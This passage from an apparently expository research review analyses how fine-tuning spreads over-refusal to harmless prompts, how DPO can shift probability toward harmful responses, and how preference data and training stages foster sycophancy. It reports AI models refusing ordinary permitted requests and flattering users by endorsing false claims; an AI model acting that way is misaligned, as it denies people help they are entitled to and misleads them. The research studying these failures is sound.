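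The effect also runs in the other direction. If the next step trains the classifier to answer the Python question, the weight on "kill" falls by 0.28. The Python logit drops to about −0.03, but the logit for killing a person also drops, from 0.50 to 0.22, so a single correction of over-refusal also weakens the refusal of a harmful request. With more steps on both examples, the weight on "person" grows, the weight on "kill" becomes negative, and the classifier refuses one prompt and answers the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, in general, if the kernel over the training examples is positive definite, some change of the weights can correct any combination of errors on them. Two prompts with similar gradients can still end up with different answers, provided that the training data contain both.

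### Over-refusal in language models

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tested whether this happens in real models. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with responses and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts, but also more "seemingly toxic" ones, meaning harmless prompts with alarming wording. By the end, the models refused more than 20% of the seemingly toxic prompts.

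The researchers then estimated the kernel between groups of 25 prompts. Similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning. This fits the toy example, but the measurement is rough because it covers only the first token of the response, a few of the most probable tokens and a subset of the weights. It also reduces each matrix to its overall size, which discards the signs. A large value therefore means that training on one prompt will strongly affect the other, but the effect could make refusal more or less likely. Seemingly toxic prompts were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. The 20,000 helpful examples should therefore have strongly affected the seemingly toxic prompts too, and we can't tell from the kernel's size alone which influence is stronger.

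The effect of refusal training partly spread to ordinary prompts. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal probability for "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. This figure is the total probability of a list of refusal phrases for one prompt, not the share of ordinary requests the model refused. It counts some responses twice, because the list includes both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request". The average over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply in this model, but in the two larger models the probability for the hurricane prompt barely moved. One possible reason for the rise is that all prompts share some features, such as the formatting around the user's message. If the toy classifier had a third feature that was present in every prompt, the first training step would also have raised the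 logit of the baking question to 0.25.

The proposed remedy changes the similarity between prompts in a short stage before the usual safety fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on 250 seemingly toxic and 500 toxic prompts, without any responses to imitate. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulled together the activations of prompts from the same group and pushed apart those from different groups, while the later layers stayed fixed. This stage took less than a minute of GPU time per model and substantially reduced the measured kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts.

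| Model | Harmless prompts answered: standard | With contrastive stage | Safe responses to harmful prompts: standard | With contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The harmless prompts in the table come from OR-Bench, which the contrastive stage did not use for training. (For the smallest model, the paper's ablation tables list 93% instead of 83% for what appears to be the same setting.) Over-refusal also fell on three other benchmarks that the stage had not used. But the stage lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science question benchmark, from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the standard version's responses slightly more often for both larger models.

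These results are better evidence for the remedy than the accompanying theory is. Lu and colleagues claim to prove that the size of the kernel is at most a weighted inner product of the two prompts' activations, plus small terms, so that pushing activations apart must reduce the kernel. But the inner product can be negative and the size of a matrix can't, so the inequality can't hold in general. The proof also fails at the step that introduces the inner product, because it shows that two quantities are both smaller than a third and then treats one as smaller than the other. The evidence that separating activations reduces the kernel therefore comes from the measurements on small groups of prompts.

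A simpler remedy would be to add seemingly toxic prompts with helpful responses to the fine-tuning data. A few such examples would have fixed the problem in the toy classifier. But when Lu and colleagues tried this with prompts from XSTest, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 75% of the safe XSTest prompts instead of 73%, a surprisingly small gain given that the training data came from the same benchmark. On OR-Bench, the larger Qwen model improved from 34% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B did not improve.

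Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models still refuse harmless prompts when the training data contain correct responses to them. Their analysis keeps the sign that the size of the kernel loses. For a harmless prompt $x'$, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful response. A step on harmful prompts, with average loss gradient $\bar g_{\mathrm{harm}}$, changes it by

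$$\Delta m(x') \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\mathrm{refuse}}(x') - g_{\mathrm{help}}(x'),\; \bar g_{\mathrm{harm}}\big\rangle$$

where the first two gradients are those that $x'$ would have if the target were a refusal or a helpful response. In the toy example this gives 0.25 for the Python question, as before. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful prompts resembled each other and lay mostly in a few directions, so their effects add up over many steps. They were also more similar to $g_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\mathrm{help}}$, which means that training on harmful prompts tends to make refusals of these harmless prompts more likely. The helpful examples push the other way, and whether over-refusal survives depends on the balance between the two.

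Chen and colleagues propose GOAL, which removes any component along the main directions of the harmful gradients from the updates on harmless prompts, and adds a contrastive loss. They report that it improves over-refusal mitigation by up to 14% relative to the next best method while preserving safety. But GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so each step on harmful prompts still raises $m$ as the formula describes. Any benefit must come from better updates on the harmless prompts or from the contrastive loss.

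Other work looks for the features that the two kinds of prompt share. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful training prompts, removes the words that directly express harmful intent, and calls what remains a refusal trigger. The activations of harmless prompts were closer to those of the triggers when the model refused the prompt than when it answered. So the shared feature may be ordinary wording that happened to occur in harmful prompts, not necessarily a violent word like "kill". However, similar activations are only indirect evidence about gradients, and the comparison doesn't show that the triggers cause the refusals.

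### How training spreads between responses

The kernel also applies to different responses to the same prompt, because the network predicts each token from the prompt and the response so far. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of many responses that were not the target. Rephrasings of the target response became more probable in the early steps because they were similar to it. As the prediction error shrank, this effect weakened, and the rephrasings became less probable as probability shifted from all other responses to the target. Randomly shuffled versions of the target, which share little with normal text, became less probable throughout training.

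By contrast, the probability of responses to other training questions kept rising, even after prompts that they did not answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from the answer to another. Refusals may spread in the same way, although Ren and Sutherland did not test this. A stock apology is the target for many harmful prompts, so it receives many such increases.

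### Where the probability goes in DPO

DPO also pushes down the probability of rejected responses, which causes the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.01 for D, and we lower D's probability with one gradient step of size one on the logits. The step lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises every other logit by that token's probability, so A's logit rises by 0.80 but B's rises by only 0.10 and C's by 0.09.

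| Token | Before | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.049 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 |

D had almost no probability to lose, so most of A's gain comes from B and C. The effect is strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely and the model strongly favours one alternative.

DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected one down. If the two responses differ in a single token after the same text, the pushes cancel on all other logits, and by this calculation the chosen token should become more probable. In longer responses, the preceding text soon differs between the two, and the pushes cancel less completely. Ren and Sutherland found that both chosen and rejected responses became less probable during DPO, as did rephrasings of both, although the gap between chosen and rejected grew as intended.

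To find out where the probability had gone, they followed the chosen response and took the model's most probable token at each position. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses (−130 to −90). Nobody had labelled these sequences as good, and they may not even make sense as complete responses. The ideal solution for DPO from the first section doesn't predict this shift, because it reweights responses by their reward and not by how probable they already were.

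Running SFT longer before DPO made the effect worse, because it made the model's predictions more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland therefore propose training on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO pushes them down. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

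*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to GRPO, which also pushes down the probability of incorrect responses, and proposes penalising some of their tokens less. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) similarly weakens the downward push on rejected responses in DPO.

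The shift can undo the behaviour the training was meant to produce. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

They attribute this to the similarity of the chosen and rejected responses, not to how unlikely the rejected one was. In their simplest example, which uses a single prompt and one-word responses, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable. The update moves the network's final activation along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes" more than "No".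 Simple arithmetic on the logits would not predict this, because it treats the words as independent.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for how similar the activations of two responses are. Removing the pairs with the highest scores from the refusal data prevented most of the damage and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Their theory assumes that training can adjust activations freely, which isn't true of real networks, but the score still identified the harmful pairs. The same dataset can contain some rejected responses that are too unlikely and others that are too similar to the chosen ones.

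The same process could in principle increase sycophancy. If a model's most probable reply already agrees with the user, lowering the probability of unlikely responses could make that reply even more probable, even if none of the preference pairs were about agreeing with users. None of these studies measured this effect.

### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel explains which prompt-response pairs change in probability together, but only given the features the network already has. In the toy example, "kill" was a feature by assumption. In a language model, the gradients depend on activations shaped by pretraining, and a high similarity between two prompts doesn't show which features make them similar.

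A second toy classifier shows the problem. It has a single feature, an estimate of how harmful the request is, which is 1.41 for killing a person, 0.71 for killing a Python process and 0 for baking bread. After the same training step, its refusal logits are 0.50, 0.25 and 0, the same as the first classifier's, even though the first responds to a word and the second has a wrong estimate of harm. Their behaviour differs once training includes a helpful answer to the Python question. The first classifier can learn to answer that question and still refuse the one about killing a person, but the second can't, because its logits for the two always have the same sign. The kernel therefore assumes part of what a mechanistic explanation would have to supply about the model's internals.

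The kernel description is also local. Large or numerous updates can change the model's features, and a kernel computed beforehand then becomes out of date. Studies of model internals examine these features directly. The contrastive stage of Lu and colleagues changes the features on purpose, and the kernel of their base models would have predicted much more over-refusal than the models showed after that stage.

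## Observation: what human preference data reward

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people pick replies that agree with them because they like to hear that they are right, and that a reward model fitted to their choices then scores agreement higher. Researchers have checked the first step directly, using several large public datasets of such choices. They found a preference for agreement, but it is small on average, it differs between datasets, and much of it is for agreeing with users who were right.

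### Anthropic's helpfulness data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more concise. It also judged which reply better matched the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these labels:

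$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they have equal amounts, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's regression weight.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views remained among the most predictive features in analyses that omitted parts of the data or other features. An authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

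The weight on agreement applies when two replies are otherwise equal, including in truthfulness. If agreeing with the user makes a reply less truthful, the predicted log-odds of preferring it become $\alpha_{\mathrm{agree}} - \alpha_{\mathrm{truth}}$, which can be positive or negative. The regression also has no term for whether the user is right, so agreement has the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. The question GPT-4 answered covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. A vegetarian recipe for someone who had asked for one would count as a match, so the weight mixes ordinary helpfulness with sycophancy.

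Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. For every misconception, they prepared a correction with an explanation, a bare denial ("I don't think that's right") and a sycophantic reply that argued for the false claim. To make the sycophantic reply convincing, they had a model write 4,096 deceptive paragraphs and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

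The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare denial 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply was a polished paragraph and the denial was a single sentence, which makes that figure less striking. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of sycophantic reply and explained correction without looking anything up. They too tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

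These crowdworkers' errors show that non-expert raters can prefer a well-argued falsehood to a correction, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such raters. But the errors don't show that people reward a reply for agreeing with them, because the crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and were not the ones being flattered.

### Checking whether the user was right

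*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are not. A language model acts as the grader and first labels each claim that the user makes. The labels include invalid ("The Great Wall of China is visible from space"), unsupported ("turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("remote work is more productive") and unverifiable ("my boss yelled at me today"). Others cover valid claims, partially valid claims, and claims based on religion or values. The grader then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags inappropriate agreement if the reply fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. This can include a hedged reply, such as one that calls the link between vaccines and autism "complex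 and still debated" but never says that the user is right.

The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items. It caught every case of inappropriate agreement that the majority found, but also flagged 24 replies that the majority cleared, so its absolute rates are probably too high.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. They kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' replies. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies, and the researchers split these choices into pairs.

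| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common outcome in every dataset, and they account for the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Without ties, the more agreeable reply wins 59% of the time in both of those datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

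The gap shrinks when only inappropriate agreement counts. Preferred replies were flagged for it more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. But in at least 80% of pairs, either both replies were flagged or neither was, so those pairs provide no evidence of a preference either way. When exactly one reply was flagged, people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These percentages come closer to the mixed-pair bias, which is what matters for training.

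People also disliked replies that made the opposite error of challenging a valid claim. When only one of two replies did this, Chatbot Arena voters chose the other 74% of the time. So part of the general preference for agreeable replies is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

The results vary much more once the claims are sorted by validity and subject:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
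|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Each entry is the gap in agreeability, in percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap is larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The table gives no margins of error and includes any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, if half were ties, a gap of 23 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

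Two other language models graded many of the same pairs, and their grades also showed a positive overall gap in all three datasets. However, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which reply was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of cases. Random grading errors tend to pull a measured gap towards zero, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than measured. Systematic errors could distort the measured gap in either direction.

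### Warmth and hedging in advice

Questions about personal problems often have no correct answer to check a reply against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, used the benchmark's measures to compare preferred and rejected replies to about 1,400 requests for advice in three preference datasets.

Preferred replies were more often emotionally validating than rejected ones (38% against 33%) and more often indirect, hedging or suggesting instead of telling the user what to do (58% against 54%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing (18% against 19%). The pattern was the same in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, where the clearest difference was in indirect wording (47% against 41%).

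Of the three measures, accepting the framing comes closest to endorsing a mistaken premise. In one of the paper's examples, a longboarder who has had bad falls and near misses with cars asks how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offers strategies, while a human reply points out that the fear is healthy. The data suggest that people like warm and tentative wording, which may be appropriate when someone is upset. They don't suggest that people generally want models to go along with their assumptions, since that preference should have shown up in this measure.

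*FIGS* (2026), which presents another test of sycophancy, criticizes ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that scored well on all three ELEPHANT measures, but most of these replies failed a separate check on whether a reply validates the user to the right degree. A developer who removed every warm reply from the preferred side of a dataset could therefore make the model colder without making it more likely to correct people.

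### Who makes the choice

Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, and they may well believe the claims in those prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers play the part of a user and pick the more helpful reply. Community Alignment was designed to study how values differ between people, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have values more explicitly in mind when they judge replies.

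The results fit a conjecture from the theory of reward gaps, that people reward agreement more when they label responses to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreeable replies to invalid moral claims, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable ones. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers judged responses to other people's misconceptions and mostly chose the correction.

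HH-RLHF fits less well. It has the largest overall gap even though its workers were only playing a part, yet its gap on invalid moral claims is small. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rises from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it falls from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people defend their own beliefs harder when the stakes are higher, while hired workers become more careful. But the high-stakes prompts in the two datasets may just cover different topics.

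None of this tests the conjecture, because the datasets differ in much more than who labels them. Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from different models, and Community Alignment contains more conversations about morality and about how users see themselves. Community Alignment's gap is also small among its English conversations, at 0.7 points, so language does not explain it.

### From recorded choices to a trained model

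Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels in these datasets but did not train a model on them. Their separate training experiment used AI judges. The audit shows that the data contain a signal in favour of agreement, but it does not show whether a model learns that signal, or in what form.

A weak signal could still have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, when only one reply in a pair inappropriately agreed, people chose it 58% of the time on average. If that probability held for every such pair, the Bradley-Terry model would give a reward gap of about 0.32. In the ideal case of RLHF, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 45% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 91% at $\beta = 10$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. This is only an illustration, because real preferences vary between prompts and real training stops short of the ideal.

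An average gap near zero does not rule out sycophancy, because optimisation acts on the reward gap for each prompt. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap in agreeability was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Training on such data could increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others.

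Claude 2's reward model, whose training data included HH-RLHF, offers some evidence about what a network learns from such choices. When Sharma and colleagues used it for best-of-N selection, models deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of users' mistakes about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, both sycophantic praise and repetition of users' mistakes increased. The reward model selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, so the advantage of agreeing depended on context and was not a fixed bonus. The reward model was also trained on AI judgments of harmlessness, so we can't attribute all its preferences to human annotators.

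The features a reward model can detect matter most for claims that are rare in the data. In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the informative pairs concern valid claims, and annotators prefer agreement in 70% of those. The other 10% concern invalid claims, and annotators prefer agreement in only 40% of those. Agreement is therefore preferred in 67% of all the pairs, and a reward model that can detect agreement but not validity learns a reward gap of about 0.71 in favour of agreement for every claim. A reward model that can also detect validity learns a gap of 0.85 for valid claims and −0.41 for invalid ones. The first would push a language model towards endorsing false claims, although the annotators usually preferred to see those claims corrected. An audit of the annotators' choices can't distinguish the two reward models, because both learned from the same labels.

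## Observation: at which training stage each behaviour appears

Testing one model at several points in its training gives more direct evidence of where its sycophancy comes from than auditing preference data does. A few developers release checkpoints from after pretraining, SFT, preference optimisation and any later stage, so researchers can ask each checkpoint the same questions. If the sycophancy score rises between two checkpoints, something in the stage between them raised it.

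Comparing a model before and after a training stage shows when a behaviour changes but doesn't fully explain why. SFT and preference optimisation differ in data, objective and number of examples, and a rise at one stage doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Base models are also hard to test because their answers depend heavily on the prompt's layout. In one test by Yang and colleagues, models gave a one-word verdict on people whom a Reddit forum had condemned. The base version of SmolLM3 absolved 0.2% of them, and the base version of OLMo 3 absolved 99.7%. Neither figure measures sycophancy, because each model gave nearly the same label regardless of the post's content.

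### Early tests of base models

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models short biographies in which a user states an opinion, followed by a question on the same topic. Larger models agreed with the user more often. Models of the same size agreed about as often whatever the number of RLHF steps, including zero. The paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained, but they may not have been plain base models, because related work at Anthropic started RLHF from models that had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant.

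Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same agreement in Google's base PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more. Instruction tuning, in this case SFT without preference data, increased it further. But nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API Base Models Are Not Sycophantic, at Any Size*, reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

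### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) at every main training stage. They used the ELEPHANT benchmark for social sycophancy, Perez and colleagues' opinion test, and SycEval, which challenges correct answers to 500 maths problems and 500 medical questions.

SycEval challenges each answer eight times, and every challenge names a wrong answer. The challenges range from a plain claim to one with an invented citation. Half come after the model's answer, and the rest come before the question in a fresh prompt. The score is the share of all challenges after which a correct answer becomes wrong, so it combines capitulation with deference.

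| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
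| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores are percentages, and a higher score means more sycophancy. The SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

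The 92% overstates the case. A model that ignores the user's view should score about 50% on the opinion test, so only the part of a score above 50% measures agreement. Tülu 3 scored 42.0 points above that level after preference optimisation. The base model accounts for 22.1 of those points, SFT for 12.7 and preference optimisation for 7.2, which is the smallest share but not a negligible one.

OLMo 3's largest single rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which follows preference optimisation. It is unclear why a stage built around checkable answers would make a model agree with more opinions. OLMo 3's developers released the prompts and rewards from this stage but not the responses, so Yang and colleagues could not examine what the model had learned from.

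SmolLM3 also has a mid-training checkpoint between its base and SFT versions. Its SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during mid-training, then more than doubled during SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT versions would wrongly suggest that SFT reduced capitulation. In the last step, SmolLM3's developers averaged the weights of the preference-optimised model with those of another checkpoint instead of training further, so the change from 48.0% to 42.6% doesn't reflect any new data or objective.

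### What the averages combine

The SycEval scores look quite different when the maths and medical questions are separate.

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: SFT | Maths: final | Medicine: base | Medicine: SFT | Medicine: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 25.2 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 60.6 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 24.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 71.9 |

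SFT made all three models much better at defending their maths answers. On medical questions, it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 give in far more often, and neither model's rate returned to its base level afterwards. The difference may arise because a model can redo a disputed calculation but can't check a medical fact in the same way, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The combined score also depends on how many questions of each kind a model answers correctly, because SycEval challenges only correct answers for this measure. The rates for Tülu 3 imply that maths supplied about a third of the challenges for the base model but 55% after SFT. If the share had stayed at a third, the SFT score would have been about 62%, slightly above the base model's 59.0%, instead of 50.9%. So the apparent improvement during SFT comes from a change in the mix of questions.

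The ELEPHANT score in the table has a similar problem, because it averages four measures and most of its jump at SFT comes from the three that concern emotional validation or indirect advice. The fourth is how often a model accepts a user's questionable premise. It was already 77% to 86% in the base models and rose by no more than 8 points by the end of training. On posts by people the forum had condemned, OLMo 3's rate of accepting the poster's framing fell from 96% in the base model to 74% in the final one. SFT clearly taught these models to sound supportive, but there is much less evidence that it taught them to accept bad premises.

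The average also leaves out some large changes during preference optimisation, not all of them towards sycophancy. On the same posts, this stage raised indirect advice by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3, but lowered OLMo 3's acceptance of the poster's framing by 17.

### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction for each final model. They used 450 questions from the opinion test, each paired with an answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed. Then they ran samples of the training data through the model and measured how far each example's average activation lay along this direction.

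SFT and preference data had similar average sycophancy scores in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But SFT used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also from SFT. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that most exposure to sycophantic data happens during SFT, but they caution that the scores are "not in and of themselves causally definitive".

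This caution is justified, because the direction may track a cheerful or personal style as much as agreement. In OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems, and a typical one is about a farmer named Mr Johnson who weighs his cows. In SmolLM3, it consists of summaries of friendly messages. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contain named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad". The direction also partly tracks the word "Agree", since strong steering made models choose that answer even when the user's own view called for "Disagree".

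Steering also gave mixed support. On 20 open-ended prompts, adding the direction raised the sycophancy score assigned by a judge model from 23 to 50 (out of 100) for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, so the increases for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 are probably not just a side effect of disturbing the network.

Even a perfect measure of sycophancy in the data would not show how much each stage contributed, because it would leave out how much each example changes the model. In DPO, much of what the chosen and rejected responses share cancels out, so a high average score for the data need not produce a large update towards sycophancy. The difference between the two matters more, and chosen responses scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three families. In SFT, an example has little effect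 once the model predicts it well.

### Gap, push and flip

Counts of changed answers can mislead even when the data and scoring are sound, so Yao and colleagues separate how strongly a model favours its answer from how much a suggestion shifts that preference. They measure both using the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters in a multiple-choice question, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

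Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the answer that the sentence $s$ suggests, $p_0$ the probabilities without the sentence and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ the probabilities with it. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)$$

$$\mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \mathrm{gap}(s)$$

The initial gap, $\mathrm{gap}_0$, is the lead. A flip means that $x$ becomes the most probable answer. A push larger than the lead doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third option could be more probable than $x$.

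Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both answer a question correctly, and the user's suggestion shifts each model by 2. The odds of the remaining options relative to the correct answer don't change.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, before | 60% | 97% |
| Suggested answer, before | 20% | 1% |
| Initial gap | 1.10 | 4.57 |
| Gap after a push of 2 | −0.90 | 2.57 |
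| Correct answer, after | 26% | 91% |
| Suggested answer, after | 65% | 7% |

The suggestion multiplied the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 7.4 in both models, but only the base model switched to the wrong answer.

The same thing happens over a whole test. Suppose a base model has gaps of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0 on five questions. A push of 2 can flip three of the answers. If training makes every gap four times as large, the same push can flip only one. If training also doubles the push to 4, two answers can flip, so the flip rate falls from 60% to 40% even though users influence the model twice as strongly.

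### Deference and capitulation in 13 checkpoints

Yao and colleagues measured these quantities in 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and dozens of suggestions that differed in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim.

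Post-training made every model firmer, multiplying the typical lead by 2 to 20. Accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. The push varied much less between easy and hard questions than the lead did, so a model's flip rate depended mostly on its leads.

The base models already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor influences the model more than a stranger who is almost always wrong. They found that a base model and its released version gave the same result in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

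The 200 cases are ten comparisons repeated over five lineages and four datasets, so they are not 200 independent tests. Several of the comparisons are easy, such as a professor's claim against a sentence that merely mentions the letter. Much of the effect in base models may come from the mention of the letter rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" mentions B without endorsing it, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B. In base models, the professor's claim or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of the mention.

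Post-training increased this extra effect to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but in the Llama models it stayed close to its level in the base models. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the ranking of speakers, but post-training can considerably increase the speakers' influence.

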